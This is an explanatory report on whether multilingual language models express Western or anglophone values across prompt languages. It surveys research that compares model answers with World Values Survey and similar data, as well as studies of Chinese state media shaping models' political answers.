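# Whether Multilingual Language Models Carry Anglophone Values into Other Languages

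## What the question means and how an answer would look

A multilingual language model is a computer program that reads and writes text in many languages. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, most of it in English, and people then ask it questions in Arabic, Hindi, Portuguese and dozens of other languages. Some of those questions are moral or political, such as whether divorce is ever justified, how much a grown daughter owes her parents, or whether a country should take in more refugees. Communities differ on such questions, sometimes widely. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to find out whether a model's answers express one set of values in every language, close to those of the English-speaking West, or different values in each language. A third possibility is that the answers shift with the prompt language (the language of the question) in ways that match no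 community.

### How one model comes to speak many languages

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a passage of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the right token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text. It uses the same parameters for every language, so whatever it learns from English text is, at least in principle, available when it writes Turkish.

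Developers rarely publish how much of each language their training data contains. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the shares from the models' output. They had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt, then used a language identifier to measure the mix of languages. They estimated that English makes up 92.3% of the pretraining text for Meta's Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, all released in 2024 or 2025. These shares are well above the 43.0% they found in a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers draw much of their data. Russian falls from 9.8% of the Common Crawl sample to 0.4% for Llama 3.1, while Qwen 3 has 22.8% Chinese and little of any other language besides English. The method is indirect, but it can be checked against the older Llama 2, whose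 language mix Meta did publish. The estimated ranking of languages correlated with the published one at 0.77 to 0.80, which supports the order of the languages better than any exact percentage.

A small share of a very large training set is still a lot of text. Takase and Honda estimate that Japanese makes up 1.8% of Llama 3.1's training data, or about 274 billion tokens. A small Llama 3.1 model can do school mathematics in Japanese, but less well than in English. It solved 53.2% of a set of problems in Japanese and 78.8% of the same problems in English.

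A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities, is a useful example because its makers documented every stage. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they pretrained the model on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English, an unusually large share. They then trained it on about four million examples of a request with a suitable reply, covering 149 languages. This stage is called instruction tuning or supervised finetuning.

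The last stage was preference tuning, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Several models wrote candidate answers to each prompt, a scoring program rated them, and training moved Apertus towards the highly rated ones. The team used an existing scoring program for most prompts but set aside 72,698 controversial ones. A classifier had marked some of these as ideologically controversial, and the team added the others from two existing collections. For these prompts, another language model rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how well it followed a "Swiss AI Charter", eleven principles that draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. The team also asked 163 Swiss residents about the principles, and on average 97.3% of those who took a side agreed that a chatbot should follow them.

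Values can therefore enter a model unintentionally through its training text and deliberately through preference tuning. The Swiss case is unusual mainly because the choice of values is documented. Such a choice can also be local, since approval from Swiss residents is no evidence of what speakers of Amharic or Tamil would want from the same model.

In *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) raised two worries about the imbalance in pretraining data. A model might absorb moral judgments from languages with plenty of text and apply them in languages with little, or it might end up with more or less random beliefs where text is scarce. In a first experiment, they used XLM-R, an earlier multilingual model, to score moral statements in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese, and the scores in any two languages correlated at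 0.92 or higher. This is weak evidence that the model applies the same morality in all five languages, because the experiment could hardly have found disagreement. The version they tested had been trained further on translated sentence pairs, which pushes sentences with the same meaning towards the same internal representation, and the statements had not been chosen to bring out cultural differences.

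### What counts as an expressed value

Researchers who compare languages mostly don't address whether a language model holds values the way a person does, which is a separate and much harder question. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question, and the researchers judge this from the responses alone. For example, if a user complains that a job does not suit them, a reply that suggests reshaping the role expresses "personal agency", while one that treats the mismatch as a chance to learn expresses "professional growth". The researchers found 3,307 such values in 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. The most common were "helpfulness" and "professionalism".

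Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, extended the method to the 20 languages that people use most with Claude. It reduced the long list to four axes, one of which runs from warmth to rigor, and controlled for what users asked about and the values they expressed. Claude leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and furthest towards rigor in English and Russian. This evidence comes from real use, which is a considerable advantage. However, the four axes capture only 15% of the variation, and they describe an assistant's manner more than its position on topics such as divorce or refugees. The analysis also does not compare the answers with what Hindi or Russian speakers value, so it cannot show whether a difference between languages brings the model closer to the people who speak them.

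### The surveys that serve as yardsticks

To compare a model with people, researchers need questions that many people in many countries have already answered. They usually take these questions from one of four instruments.

The World Values Survey (WVS) has run since 1981 in waves of about five years. It asks national samples about family, religion, work, politics, trust and morality, often on scales from 1 to 10, and publishes the results question by question. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and its eighth began in January 2024 and was to last until 2026, according to the World Values Survey. The European Values Study (EVS) is its European counterpart. *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, from the German data archive GESIS, describes an agreement under which the EVS has organized the fieldwork in Europe since 2017 and the WVS has organized it elsewhere, with a common core of questions.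 The joint collection has 102 surveys and more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports that fieldwork for a new European wave began in December 2025, so some of the human data that researchers have compared with models' answers will soon be a wave out of date.

Geert Hofstede's survey came out of management research. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) traces it to a study of 116,000 IBM employees in 40 countries. The current version has 24 questions and gives scores on six dimensions, including individualism and "power distance", which is roughly how far people accept that power is unequal. Critics object that the survey equates cultures with countries and that its picture of cultures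 is outdated. It is also awkward to use with language models, because some questions are about the respondent's health or how often they feel nervous.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, by the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, is narrower. It asks which considerations people find relevant when they judge right and wrong, and which moral statements they accept. The 30-item version scores five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A 2023 revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. If the WVS showed that two communities disagree about divorce, their answers to this questionnaire might suggest why.

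Much of psychology used to rest on studies of people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan named these societies WEIRD and argued that people in them are often outliers and a poor basis for claims about humans in general. Research on language models often uses the label, but it does not mean "anglophone". The Netherlands is WEIRD and Dutch-speaking, while millions of people use English in Nigeria and India, which are not WEIRD. Evidence that a model leans towards WEIRD values therefore does not show whether it leans towards the values of English speakers in particular.

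Arora and colleagues worked with models that fill in a missing word, so they turned each survey question into a statement with a gap, such as one that calls time for personal or home life either "important" or "unimportant". They translated the statements into 13 languages and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two words. Researchers ask current chat models for a number instead. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 items from the WVS and Hofstede's survey to ten models in 11 languages. Each item came in four forms, some with a cultural framing, meaning an explicit instruction to answer as a person from a named country. Every combination was run 12 times, which produced 332,640 answers. Repetition is needed because a model's questionnaire answers can change with the wording or the order of the options.

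Translation can also change a question's meaning. The English WVS asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes that the official German version refers to intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version to sex outside a formal, marital relationship. A model that answers differently in English and Arabic may only be answering different questions. This is less of a problem when comparing the model with human respondents, provided the researchers give it the same wording the respondents heard.

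### GPT-3's American accent

The question about languages grew out of a small study of a single model. GPT-3, which OpenAI launched in 2020, was trained on text that was over 93% English, with French second at 1.8%. Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, suspected that the mainstream values of the dominant culture in that text would influence what the model wrote. They gave it passages with a clear moral or political stance, from countries and in languages they knew, and asked for a summary, for instance one that a second-grader could follow. They ran each test three to five times and looked for summaries that changed the stance, which a faithful summary would keep.

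In almost every batch of outputs, at least one had drifted from the values of the original text, and more often two or three had. The model turned a section of Australia's firearms law into a warning about lost liberties, Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on admitting refugees into a case for limiting immigration, and a French official text on secularism into something hostile to Muslims and to freedom. Johnson and colleagues compared these results with survey figures. In the World Values Survey, for example, 69.5% of American respondents preferred freedom to security, against 51.2% of Australians. The drift was often weaker when the text had an American author. Some passages kept their original values, among them a speech by Tarana Burke, who founded the #MeToo movement, and an Indigenous manifesto from Colombia, which the model mostly repeated.

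This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers chose the passages and judged the summaries themselves, and a handful of runs per passage is too few to establish a stable rate. Some of the failures look more like incompetence than American bias. GPT-3 summarized a French excerpt from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* as a call to rape, and it garbled both Lithuanian history and the Lithuanian language. Some of the survey comparisons are also loose. The discussion of the Merkel result compares the 32% of Americans who thought that immigration raises unemployment with the 49.9% of Germans who disagreed, but those figures measure different things. The firearms case is the most convincing because the distortion matched the direction of a real difference between the two publics.

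The phrase has nonetheless remained in use. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the accent as the model's "normative centre of gravity". But a tendency in summaries does not show what happens when an Arabic speaker and an English speaker ask the same thing. To find that out, researchers have to ask the same question in different languages and know what the speakers of each language think.

### Three measures and four outcomes

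In a hypothetical survey, people rate the statement "It is acceptable to marry against one's parents' wishes" from 1 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). English speakers average 7 and Arabic speakers average 2. A researcher then asks a model to rate the statement in English and in Arabic, and can make three measurements from the two answers.

*Cross-language consistency* is how far the model gives the same answer in both languages. The smaller the gap between its answers, the more consistent it is, whatever people think. *Community fit* is how close the answer in a language comes to that of the language's speakers, so there is one fit for English and another for Arabic. *Retained difference* is the share of the human disagreement that survives in the model:

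retained difference = (model's English answer − model's Arabic answer) ÷ (English speakers' average − Arabic speakers' average)

Here the divisor is 7 − 2 = 5. A value of 1 means that the model's answers differ between the languages by as much as the communities' answers do, and in the same direction. A value of 0 means that the model's answers do not differ between the languages, and a negative value means that they differ in the opposite direction from the communities' answers.

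| Model's answer in English | Model's answer in Arabic | Distance from English speakers | Distance from Arabic speakers | Retained difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| 7.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.6 |

If models carry anglophone values into other languages, they resemble the one that answers 7.0 and 6.5, and an Arabic speaker gets nearly the same answer in Arabic as an English speaker gets in English. If each language brings out its own values, they resemble the one that answers 7.0 and 2.5. If the answers shift without following either community, they resemble the one that answers 3.0 and 6.0, where changing the language has a large effect and moves the model away from both communities.

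The model that answers 4.5 twice has a single set of values, as the first view predicts, but they are not the values of English speakers. Its retained difference of 0 is almost the same as the 0.1 of the model that does carry English values over, and only community fit distinguishes the two. A study that reports only high consistency therefore shows that a model's values are shared across languages, but not whose values they are.

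The measures also constrain one another. A perfectly consistent model gives the same number in both languages, and that number's distances from 7 and 2 must add up to at least 5. If the model answers 7, it misses the Arabic speakers' answer by 5. If it answers 4.5, it misses each group's answer by 2.5. Where communities disagree, then, a developer can make a model consistent only by accepting a worse fit with at least one of them, and has to decide how to divide the error.

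Retained difference has limitations. A model that answers 10 in English and 5 in Arabic scores a perfect 1.0 even though its answers are three points too high for both communities. One that answers 9 and 1 scores 1.6 because it exaggerates the contrast, as a stereotype would. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the communities nearly agree. If their averages were 5.1 and 5.0, a model that answered 5.3 and 5.0 would have a retained difference of 3. Hofstede's scores, by contrast, cannot support a claim about fit. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that each dimension contains an unreported constant, which rules out comparing absolute scores. If the constant is the same for every country, it cancels out when one score is subtracted from another, so the scores can still support a claim about differences.

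### Averages, countries and languages

Averages like the 7 and the 2 in the example don't show how much speakers disagree. English speakers would average 7 if two thirds of them answered 10 and the other third answered 1. A model that answered 7 would then match the average but no individual speaker. Real surveys contain milder cases. In the survey data that Johnson and colleagues cite, Australians split 51.2% to 46.5% between freedom and security, so it is odd to speak of a single Australian value on that point. More than a quarter of the Americans chose security. One remedy is to compare the full range of answers and how common each one is, instead of the averages.

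The other simplification is to treat a country as a stand-in for a language. A language community consists of people who share a language, or a variety of one, and norms for using it, but the surveys sample residents of countries. One country can contain several language communities, so the World Values Survey required each national team to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. Johnson and colleagues observe that English, Spanish and Russian are each spoken in many countries. The English speakers in the example might be Texans, Scots or Nigerians, and their averages are unlikely to all be 7.

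Researchers use countries as stand-ins for languages, knowing that the match is imperfect. *LLMs and Cultural Values* pairs each language with one country, or in Hofstede's data with a pooled group of Arab countries, and calls the equation of culture with country a "gross simplification". Arora and colleagues picked languages whose speakers live mostly in one country or region, such as Greek, Korean and Vietnamese. That makes the comparison cleaner, but it excludes English, Arabic and Spanish, whose speakers include many of the people the question is about. Until surveys sample by language, a model's fit with "Arabic speakers" will usually mean its fit with Egyptians or with some average of Arab countries, and a good fit with either is weak evidence about Moroccans or about Arabic speakers in Marseille.

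## The case that models carry one largely Western set of values into every language

A person can speak fluent Turkish without sharing the opinions of most Turks, and the same may be true of a language model. It can learn a language's grammar and vocabulary and use them to express judgments that come mostly from English text or from preference tuning. In its strongest form, this view holds that a model's answers can vary between languages, but that they vary less than the communities' opinions do and centre on views close to those of Western publics. Retained difference would then be well below 1, and community fit would be good for Western publics and poor for most others. The view also predicts that a model can get better at a language without getting closer to what its speakers think.

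### A Western default in English

The best-known evidence comes from English prompts alone. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on a "cultural map" devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which turns answers to ten survey questions into a position on two axes. One axis runs from concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues asked the models the same ten questions, telling them to answer as "an average human being" or something similar, and measured each model's distance on the map from 107 countries and territories.

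All five models, which OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024, expressed values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries and farthest from those of African and Islamic ones. GPT-4o's distance was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models scored similarly on self-expression but differed more on the secular axis, with no trend from older to newer models.

Tao and colleagues then added a cultural framing for each country in turn. The average distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of each country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance for Jordan fell to 0.36. GPT-4o could therefore answer much as Jordanians do, but it did not do so by default. For Finland, the framing increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43.

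The map is coarse, since its two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions. More importantly for the question about languages, Tao and colleagues asked everything in English, while a Jordanian would probably ask in Arabic.

### One model in each country's survey languages

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, put 13 survey questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. The questions have the same wording in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Each asks whether an action, such as divorce or cheating on taxes, can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The prompt contained the official wording and an instruction to answer without comment, but no cultural framing. The researchers asked each question ten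 times in each language and averaged the answers.

To turn the model's answers in each language into country scores, they weighted each language by its share of the country's survey interviews. In Switzerland, about 70% of the interviews were in German, 25% in French and 5% in Italian, so the model's Swiss score on divorce is 0.70 times its German answer plus 0.25 times its French answer plus 0.05 times its Italian one. Each country then has up to 13 scores from the model and a matching set from its survey respondents.

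The model's answers varied substantially between languages, which rules out the crudest version of the view, that the model gives the same answer translated into every language. Languages that produced similar answers did not clearly belong to the same language families. The model's scores still correlated best with the survey, and differed from it least, in English-speaking and Western European countries.

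The main analysis concerns the distances between countries. For any two countries, Vicario and colleagues take the difference between their scores on each question, square it, average the squares and take the square root:

distance = √(average over the questions of (country A's score − country B's score)²)

They do this once with the survey averages and once with the model's scores, then subtract the second distance from the first. A positive result means the two countries are closer together in the model's answers than in the survey. Suppose two countries average 9 and 2 on divorce, and 2 and 1 on bribery. The differences are 7 and 1, the average of their squares is 25, and the distance is 5. If the model's scores are 8 and 7 on divorce, and 2 and 1 on bribery, its distance is 1, and the result is 4. Squaring gives most of the weight to the questions on which countries differ most, so a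 model can greatly shrink the distance by narrowing the gap on a few of them.

The distances shrank mainly between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world. Within each group they tended to grow slightly, except between countries that share a language. GPT-4o-mini therefore reduced the difference that should disappear if models carry one largely Western set of values into every language, but it did not make all countries alike.

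Part of this reduction follows from the design. The model has only one set of answers per language, so Argentina and Mexico, where all the interviews were in Spanish, get identical scores whatever their publics think. The design also affects comparisons across the WEIRD divide. English answers make up 86% of Kenya's score and 98% of that of the United States, which brings their scores closer together whatever the model's values are. Vicario and colleagues do not report how much of the reduction remains without such pairs. The design matches what users experience, because a Kenyan who asks in English without mentioning Kenya gets the same answers as an American. But it can't account for any reduction between, say, the United States and Jordan, where all the interviews were in Arabic.

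### Where the compression comes from

A smaller distance between two countries also doesn't show which of them has moved, since scores halfway between the two publics would shrink it too. To see where the answers gather, Vicario and colleagues subtracted the model's score on each question from the survey average in every country, rescaled the results so that questions with large gaps would not dominate, and grouped the questions whose gaps followed a similar pattern across countries. They found four groups.

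| Questions | GPT-4o-mini's answers compared with the survey |
|---|---|
| Claiming benefits without entitlement, avoiding fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Near "never justifiable" almost everywhere, and stricter than most publics |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Within the range of WEIRD publics in nearly every language, with large gaps elsewhere |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than publics outside WEIRD countries, with mixed gaps inside them |
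| Political violence | More accepting than most publics, with larger differences between countries |

Only the questions about sexuality, family and the end of life fit the view well. Vicario and colleagues attribute most of the compression between WEIRD and other countries to those questions.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these gaps, however. One passage describes the model as "more restrictive" than publics outside the WEIRD countries on homosexuality, abortion and the rest. This is almost certainly an error. WEIRD publics accept these things more than others do, and the model's answers cluster in the WEIRD range, so the model must be more accepting than the other publics. The paper's formula also supports this reading. It subtracts the model's score from the survey's, and the paper describes most of the gaps as negative, so the model's scores are higher. The formula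 is not conclusive by itself, because the paper also calls the gaps on taxes and bribes negative, even though the model is plainly stricter than people on those issues.

The other groups give the view less support. GPT-4o-mini condemned tax cheating and bribery more firmly than Western publics do, so its answers there don't match Western opinion. They look more like the caution of a commercial assistant, although the experiment can't confirm that. On the death penalty, suicide and prostitution, the paper reports a consistent shift outside the WEIRD countries in its results section, but finds no strong distortion along cultural lines in its discussion. On political violence, the differences between countries grew, contrary to the prediction, but that group contains only one question, and the answers may depend on how severe the phrase sounds in each language.

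The convergence on Western values rests mainly on five of the 13 questions. These five concern personal morality, where publics disagree most, so they matter more than their number suggests. But the answers come from one small model of the GPT-4 generation, which Vicario and colleagues chose because models of that generation were so widely used. The result therefore describes well the models many people have already used, but it is a poor guide to those of late 2026.

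### Does a better command of the language help?

If the problem were only that models are weak in some languages, it should fade as they improve. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with nine models from three families: Google's Gemma 2, OLMo 2 from the research institute AI2, and OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

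Without naming a country, the researchers asked each model to imagine interviewing ten people on a topic and to summarize the replies. They avoided asking for the model's own opinion because models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. Another language model then marked each reply as for, against or neither. The score was the share in favour among replies that took a side, so seven for, one against and two neither gave 7/8, or 0.875. The researchers compared these scores with the share of real survey respondents in favour, using a rank correlation, which is high when the topics that are popular among the imagined respondents are also popular among the real ones. This measures community fit across many topics at once, but not whether the model's overall level of support is right.

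To separate language ability from other influences, they fitted a regression that works roughly like this:

community fit = the model's own baseline + a × self-consistency + b × language ability + error

Language ability is the model's score on standard tests, and self-consistency is how well its answers agree when it is asked about the same topic again. The regression estimates a separate *a* for each language and a separate *b* for each family in each language. A positive *b* means that the more able models in a family fit the population better after controlling for self-consistency, since erratic answers cannot fit any population well.

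| Family | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| OLMo 2 | 0.44 | 0.29 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| OpenAI | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.24 | −0.30 |

Gemma models with better language skills had better fit in every language, while OpenAI models with better skills had worse fit in English and Portuguese. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest a threshold: better skills help a weak model understand the task, but beyond some point the preferences of developers and raters matter more. That would be consistent with the pattern, but each family contributes only three models, which is very few for estimating a slope. The more robust finding is that self-consistency predicted fit in all four languages, with coefficients from about 0.4 to 0.7. The models' answers were also less stable than resampled human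 survey data, so some of the poor fit is noise rather than a foreign set of values.

Rystrøm and colleagues also asked whether a model's answers in a language fit Americans better than people in the countries where that language is native. All nine models leaned towards the United States in English (compared with other English-speaking countries, such as Kenya and the United Kingdom) and in Portuguese. Only one did in Danish, and none did in Dutch. They point out that Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country, so text in those languages may reflect more uniform values.

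These results count against the idea that models default to American values, but less clearly against a default to Western values. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's answers in English were closer to the values of the Netherlands than to those of almost any other country, at a distance of 0.21. A model that expressed the same north-western European values in every language would match Dutch values well when it answered in Dutch, without having adapted to them. A language such as Hindi or Arabic would be a harder test.

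The finding about the United States is also fragile. An earlier preprint by Rystrøm and colleagues reported nearly the reverse, with five of six models leaning towards American values in Dutch and none in Portuguese. The same six models appear in the published version, so the three additional OLMo models cannot explain the change. Between versions, the researchers switched to a newer model for marking the replies and made other revisions. The effect of language ability for OpenAI's models in English also changed, from 0.11 to −0.24, and both figures were statistically significant. Both versions support the broader conclusion that gains in language ability do not reliably improve fit.

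### Smaller differences in other tests

Several studies have found that models understate moral disagreement between societies, though not all of them address prompt language. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, gave small models pairs of English sentences, such as one that calls abortion in the United States "always justifiable" and one that calls it "never justifiable". A model's moral score for a country was the difference between the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. Across the moral questions of the World Values Survey, the average variance between countries was 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models. People in different countries differed most over sex before marriage and homosexuality, but the models' scores on both topics barely varied between countries.

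Mohammadi and colleagues found no convincing advantage for multilingual models. The two in the comparison had the lowest variance (BLOOM, 0.004) and the highest (Qwen, 0.021), with the English-only models in between. These results are weak evidence about current systems because the models were tiny by present standards. The largest had 774 million parameters, and the multilingual ones had about 500 million. All the prompts were in English, so the experiment tested what models associate with country names, not how they answer in other languages. The researchers interpreted the models' high average scores as a rather liberal outlook. But the questions include theft and wife-beating, so an average on the "justifiable" side probably means that the model misinterpreted the task.

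Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to compare models with people in 19 cultural contexts. He too found that models understate the moral differences between cultures, and that larger models do not consistently do better.

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) used stories instead of questionnaires. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, translated each into all 14 languages, and asked three readers per language to write the moral of each story. They then had models do the same in the role of a native speaker from the reader's country. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced morals that were much more alike across languages than the readers' were. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's moral in 12 of the 14 languages. Prompting in each language, instead of only describing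 the speaker, made GPT-4o's morals even more alike and Gemini's less alike, but both models' morals were still much more alike than the readers'.

This is weaker evidence of lost cultural difference than it seems. On a scale where identical morals score 1, morals written by two people in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. The average for two people writing in the same language was only 0.011 higher, so nearly all the human variety was between individuals rather than languages. A single model lacks that individual variety in any language, so its morals would look too similar across languages even if it preserved every cultural difference. The models overused values that were already common in the human morals, such as security and benevolence, and neglected rarer ones, such as power and pleasure. They did not converge on anything specifically Western. Readers also preferred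 GPT-4o's morals to human ones, including those from their own country and language.

### The cause of the convergence

The evidence supports a limited version of this view. Some widely used models have expressed judgments on personal morality that are closer to those of Western publics than to those of others, and asking in the local language has not removed the gap. These values are probably not specifically anglophone, since *LLMs and Cultural Values* found models leaning towards the Netherlands, Germany and Japan as well as the United States.

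Comparing finished models with surveys cannot show why the answers converge. Tao and colleagues offered three guesses: the English prompts, the mix of training text, and the values of a development team based in the United States. Vicario and colleagues removed the English prompts and still found convergence in GPT-4o-mini, so prompts can't be the whole explanation. The other two are hard to tell apart because most of the models in these studies were trained on a large share of English text and have an American developer. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) similarly criticizes the wider literature for drawing its evidence of a Western skew almost entirely from American-made models.

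Rystrøm and colleagues tried to use Danish and Dutch to test whether a model's values come from its pretraining text or from later training, which is mostly in English. They reasoned that a model writing in Danish should match Danish values in the first case and American values in the second. The published results favour the pretraining text, but a model with a single north-western European outlook in every language would have produced them too.

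Answers that look Western may also result from a poor grasp of the language. A model with this problem may answer erratically, and the average of erratic answers on a scale from 1 to 10 drifts towards the middle. Where a public rates homosexuality close to 1, that drift looks like a move towards Western opinion. Vicario and colleagues averaged ten answers per question, which steadies the estimate but does not remove the drift. Looking at the spread of the ten answers would help, because a model that answers 6 every time is consistent, while one that alternates between 2 and 10 has the same average but is not. To find out whether English text or later training is responsible, researchers have to change one of them in the same model and see whether its answers in other languages change.

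## The case that each language brings out different values

A model learns Chinese from Chinese text and Arabic from Arabic text, and the people who wrote those texts did not all praise and condemn the same things. According to the second view, the model learns some of their judgments along with the language. In the training text, Chinese words appear mostly among other Chinese words, so a question in Chinese should make answers that resemble Chinese writing more likely. The strongest version of this view predicts a retained difference near 1 and good community fit in every language. A weaker version predicts only that a language's text shifts the model's answers towards the judgments in that text, whether or not most speakers share them.

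GPT-4o-mini's answers to survey questions about morality varied substantially between languages. Both versions predict this, but it could have many causes. The most thorough attempt to trace such variation to training text concerns opinions about governments.

### From state media to a model's answers

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that test whether governments that control their media also influence language models. Five are about China, where the state scripts some news articles and researchers can trace the scripted wording.

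The first study looked for this wording in CulturaX, an open collection of training text with 189.5 million Chinese documents. The researchers compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in two sets of articles, one of scripted news and one from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. A document counted as a match if its similarity to either set reached 0.2, where 1 would mean the same sequences in the same proportions. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times as many as come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention the party's plenums, 24% matched. The companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* explains the method.

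Only about 12% of these documents came from known government or news domains, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, so a developer could not remove the material just by blocking those sites. A score of 0.2 indicates substantial overlap in wording, but some matches may be documents that quote official phrases to discuss or criticize them.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorized phrases from state-coordinated media. It took 1,000 distinctive phrases from those media and 1,000 from general web text, gave each model the first half of each phrase, and checked whether the continuation closely matched the second half. The OpenAI and Anthropic models completed 3% to 10% of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general phrases. The companion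 page *Memorization Evidence* reports higher rates for newer models, although these were allowed answers four times as long and were told more clearly to continue the text. Memorized phrases are good evidence that a model has seen the material, but they don't show that the material affects its answers to other questions.

The third study, by Waight and colleagues, tested that directly by changing the training text. They took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on little or no Chinese state media, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news, or general web text from CulturaX. They then compared its answers about China's leaders, institutions and politics with those of a baseline version without the extra pretraining. If the documents had no effect, each version would give the more favourable answer about half the time. After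 only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese nearly 80% of the time. The baseline model described China as an autocracy, while the model retrained on 64,000 scripted articles described it as a democracy.

The versions differed only in the text they received, so that text caused the differences in their answers. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news and then general Chinese web text. Scripted articles therefore have an influence beyond that of Chinese text in general.

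Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones, so 6,400 articles scattered through a normal training run would probably have much less effect than they did in the experiment. The 80% figure counts how often answers became more favourable, not by how much.

The companion page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that answers in languages other than Chinese also became more favourable, especially in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. The effect was stronger in Chinese than in English, as the second view predicts, but the spillover shows that training on text in one language can also affect a model's judgments in others. The first view relies on this mechanism, though here the source is Chinese rather than English.

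### The same question in Chinese and English

The fourth and fifth studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models, whose training data the researchers could not change. The researchers asked the models political questions in Chinese and English and compared the answers. Nine human raters, who did not know which answer came from which language, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that were not about China, the result was no different from chance, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

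Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that, with language models as judges, the share ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions real users had asked chatbots. The audited models were from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers have since repeated the audit with nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The companion page *Model Audit* reports that all nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. The result for DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 59% because its English answers were already strongly pro-China, so a small gap between languages does not show that a model is neutral.

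Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found a similar effect with a different method. They asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts on 60 political issues, half about China and half about the United States. The requests were neutral. Another model, which the researchers had checked against human labels, classified each text as favourable, neutral or critical. The table shows the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones.

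| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On China issues, all four models were much more favourable in Chinese, by 17 to 43 points. On American issues, the shifts were smaller, and the American models became slightly more favourable in Chinese while the Chinese ones became more critical. If each language simply brought out the outlook of the text written in it, all four should have moved in the same direction on American issues too. Across all the issues, prompt language had a somewhat larger average effect than the country of the developer.

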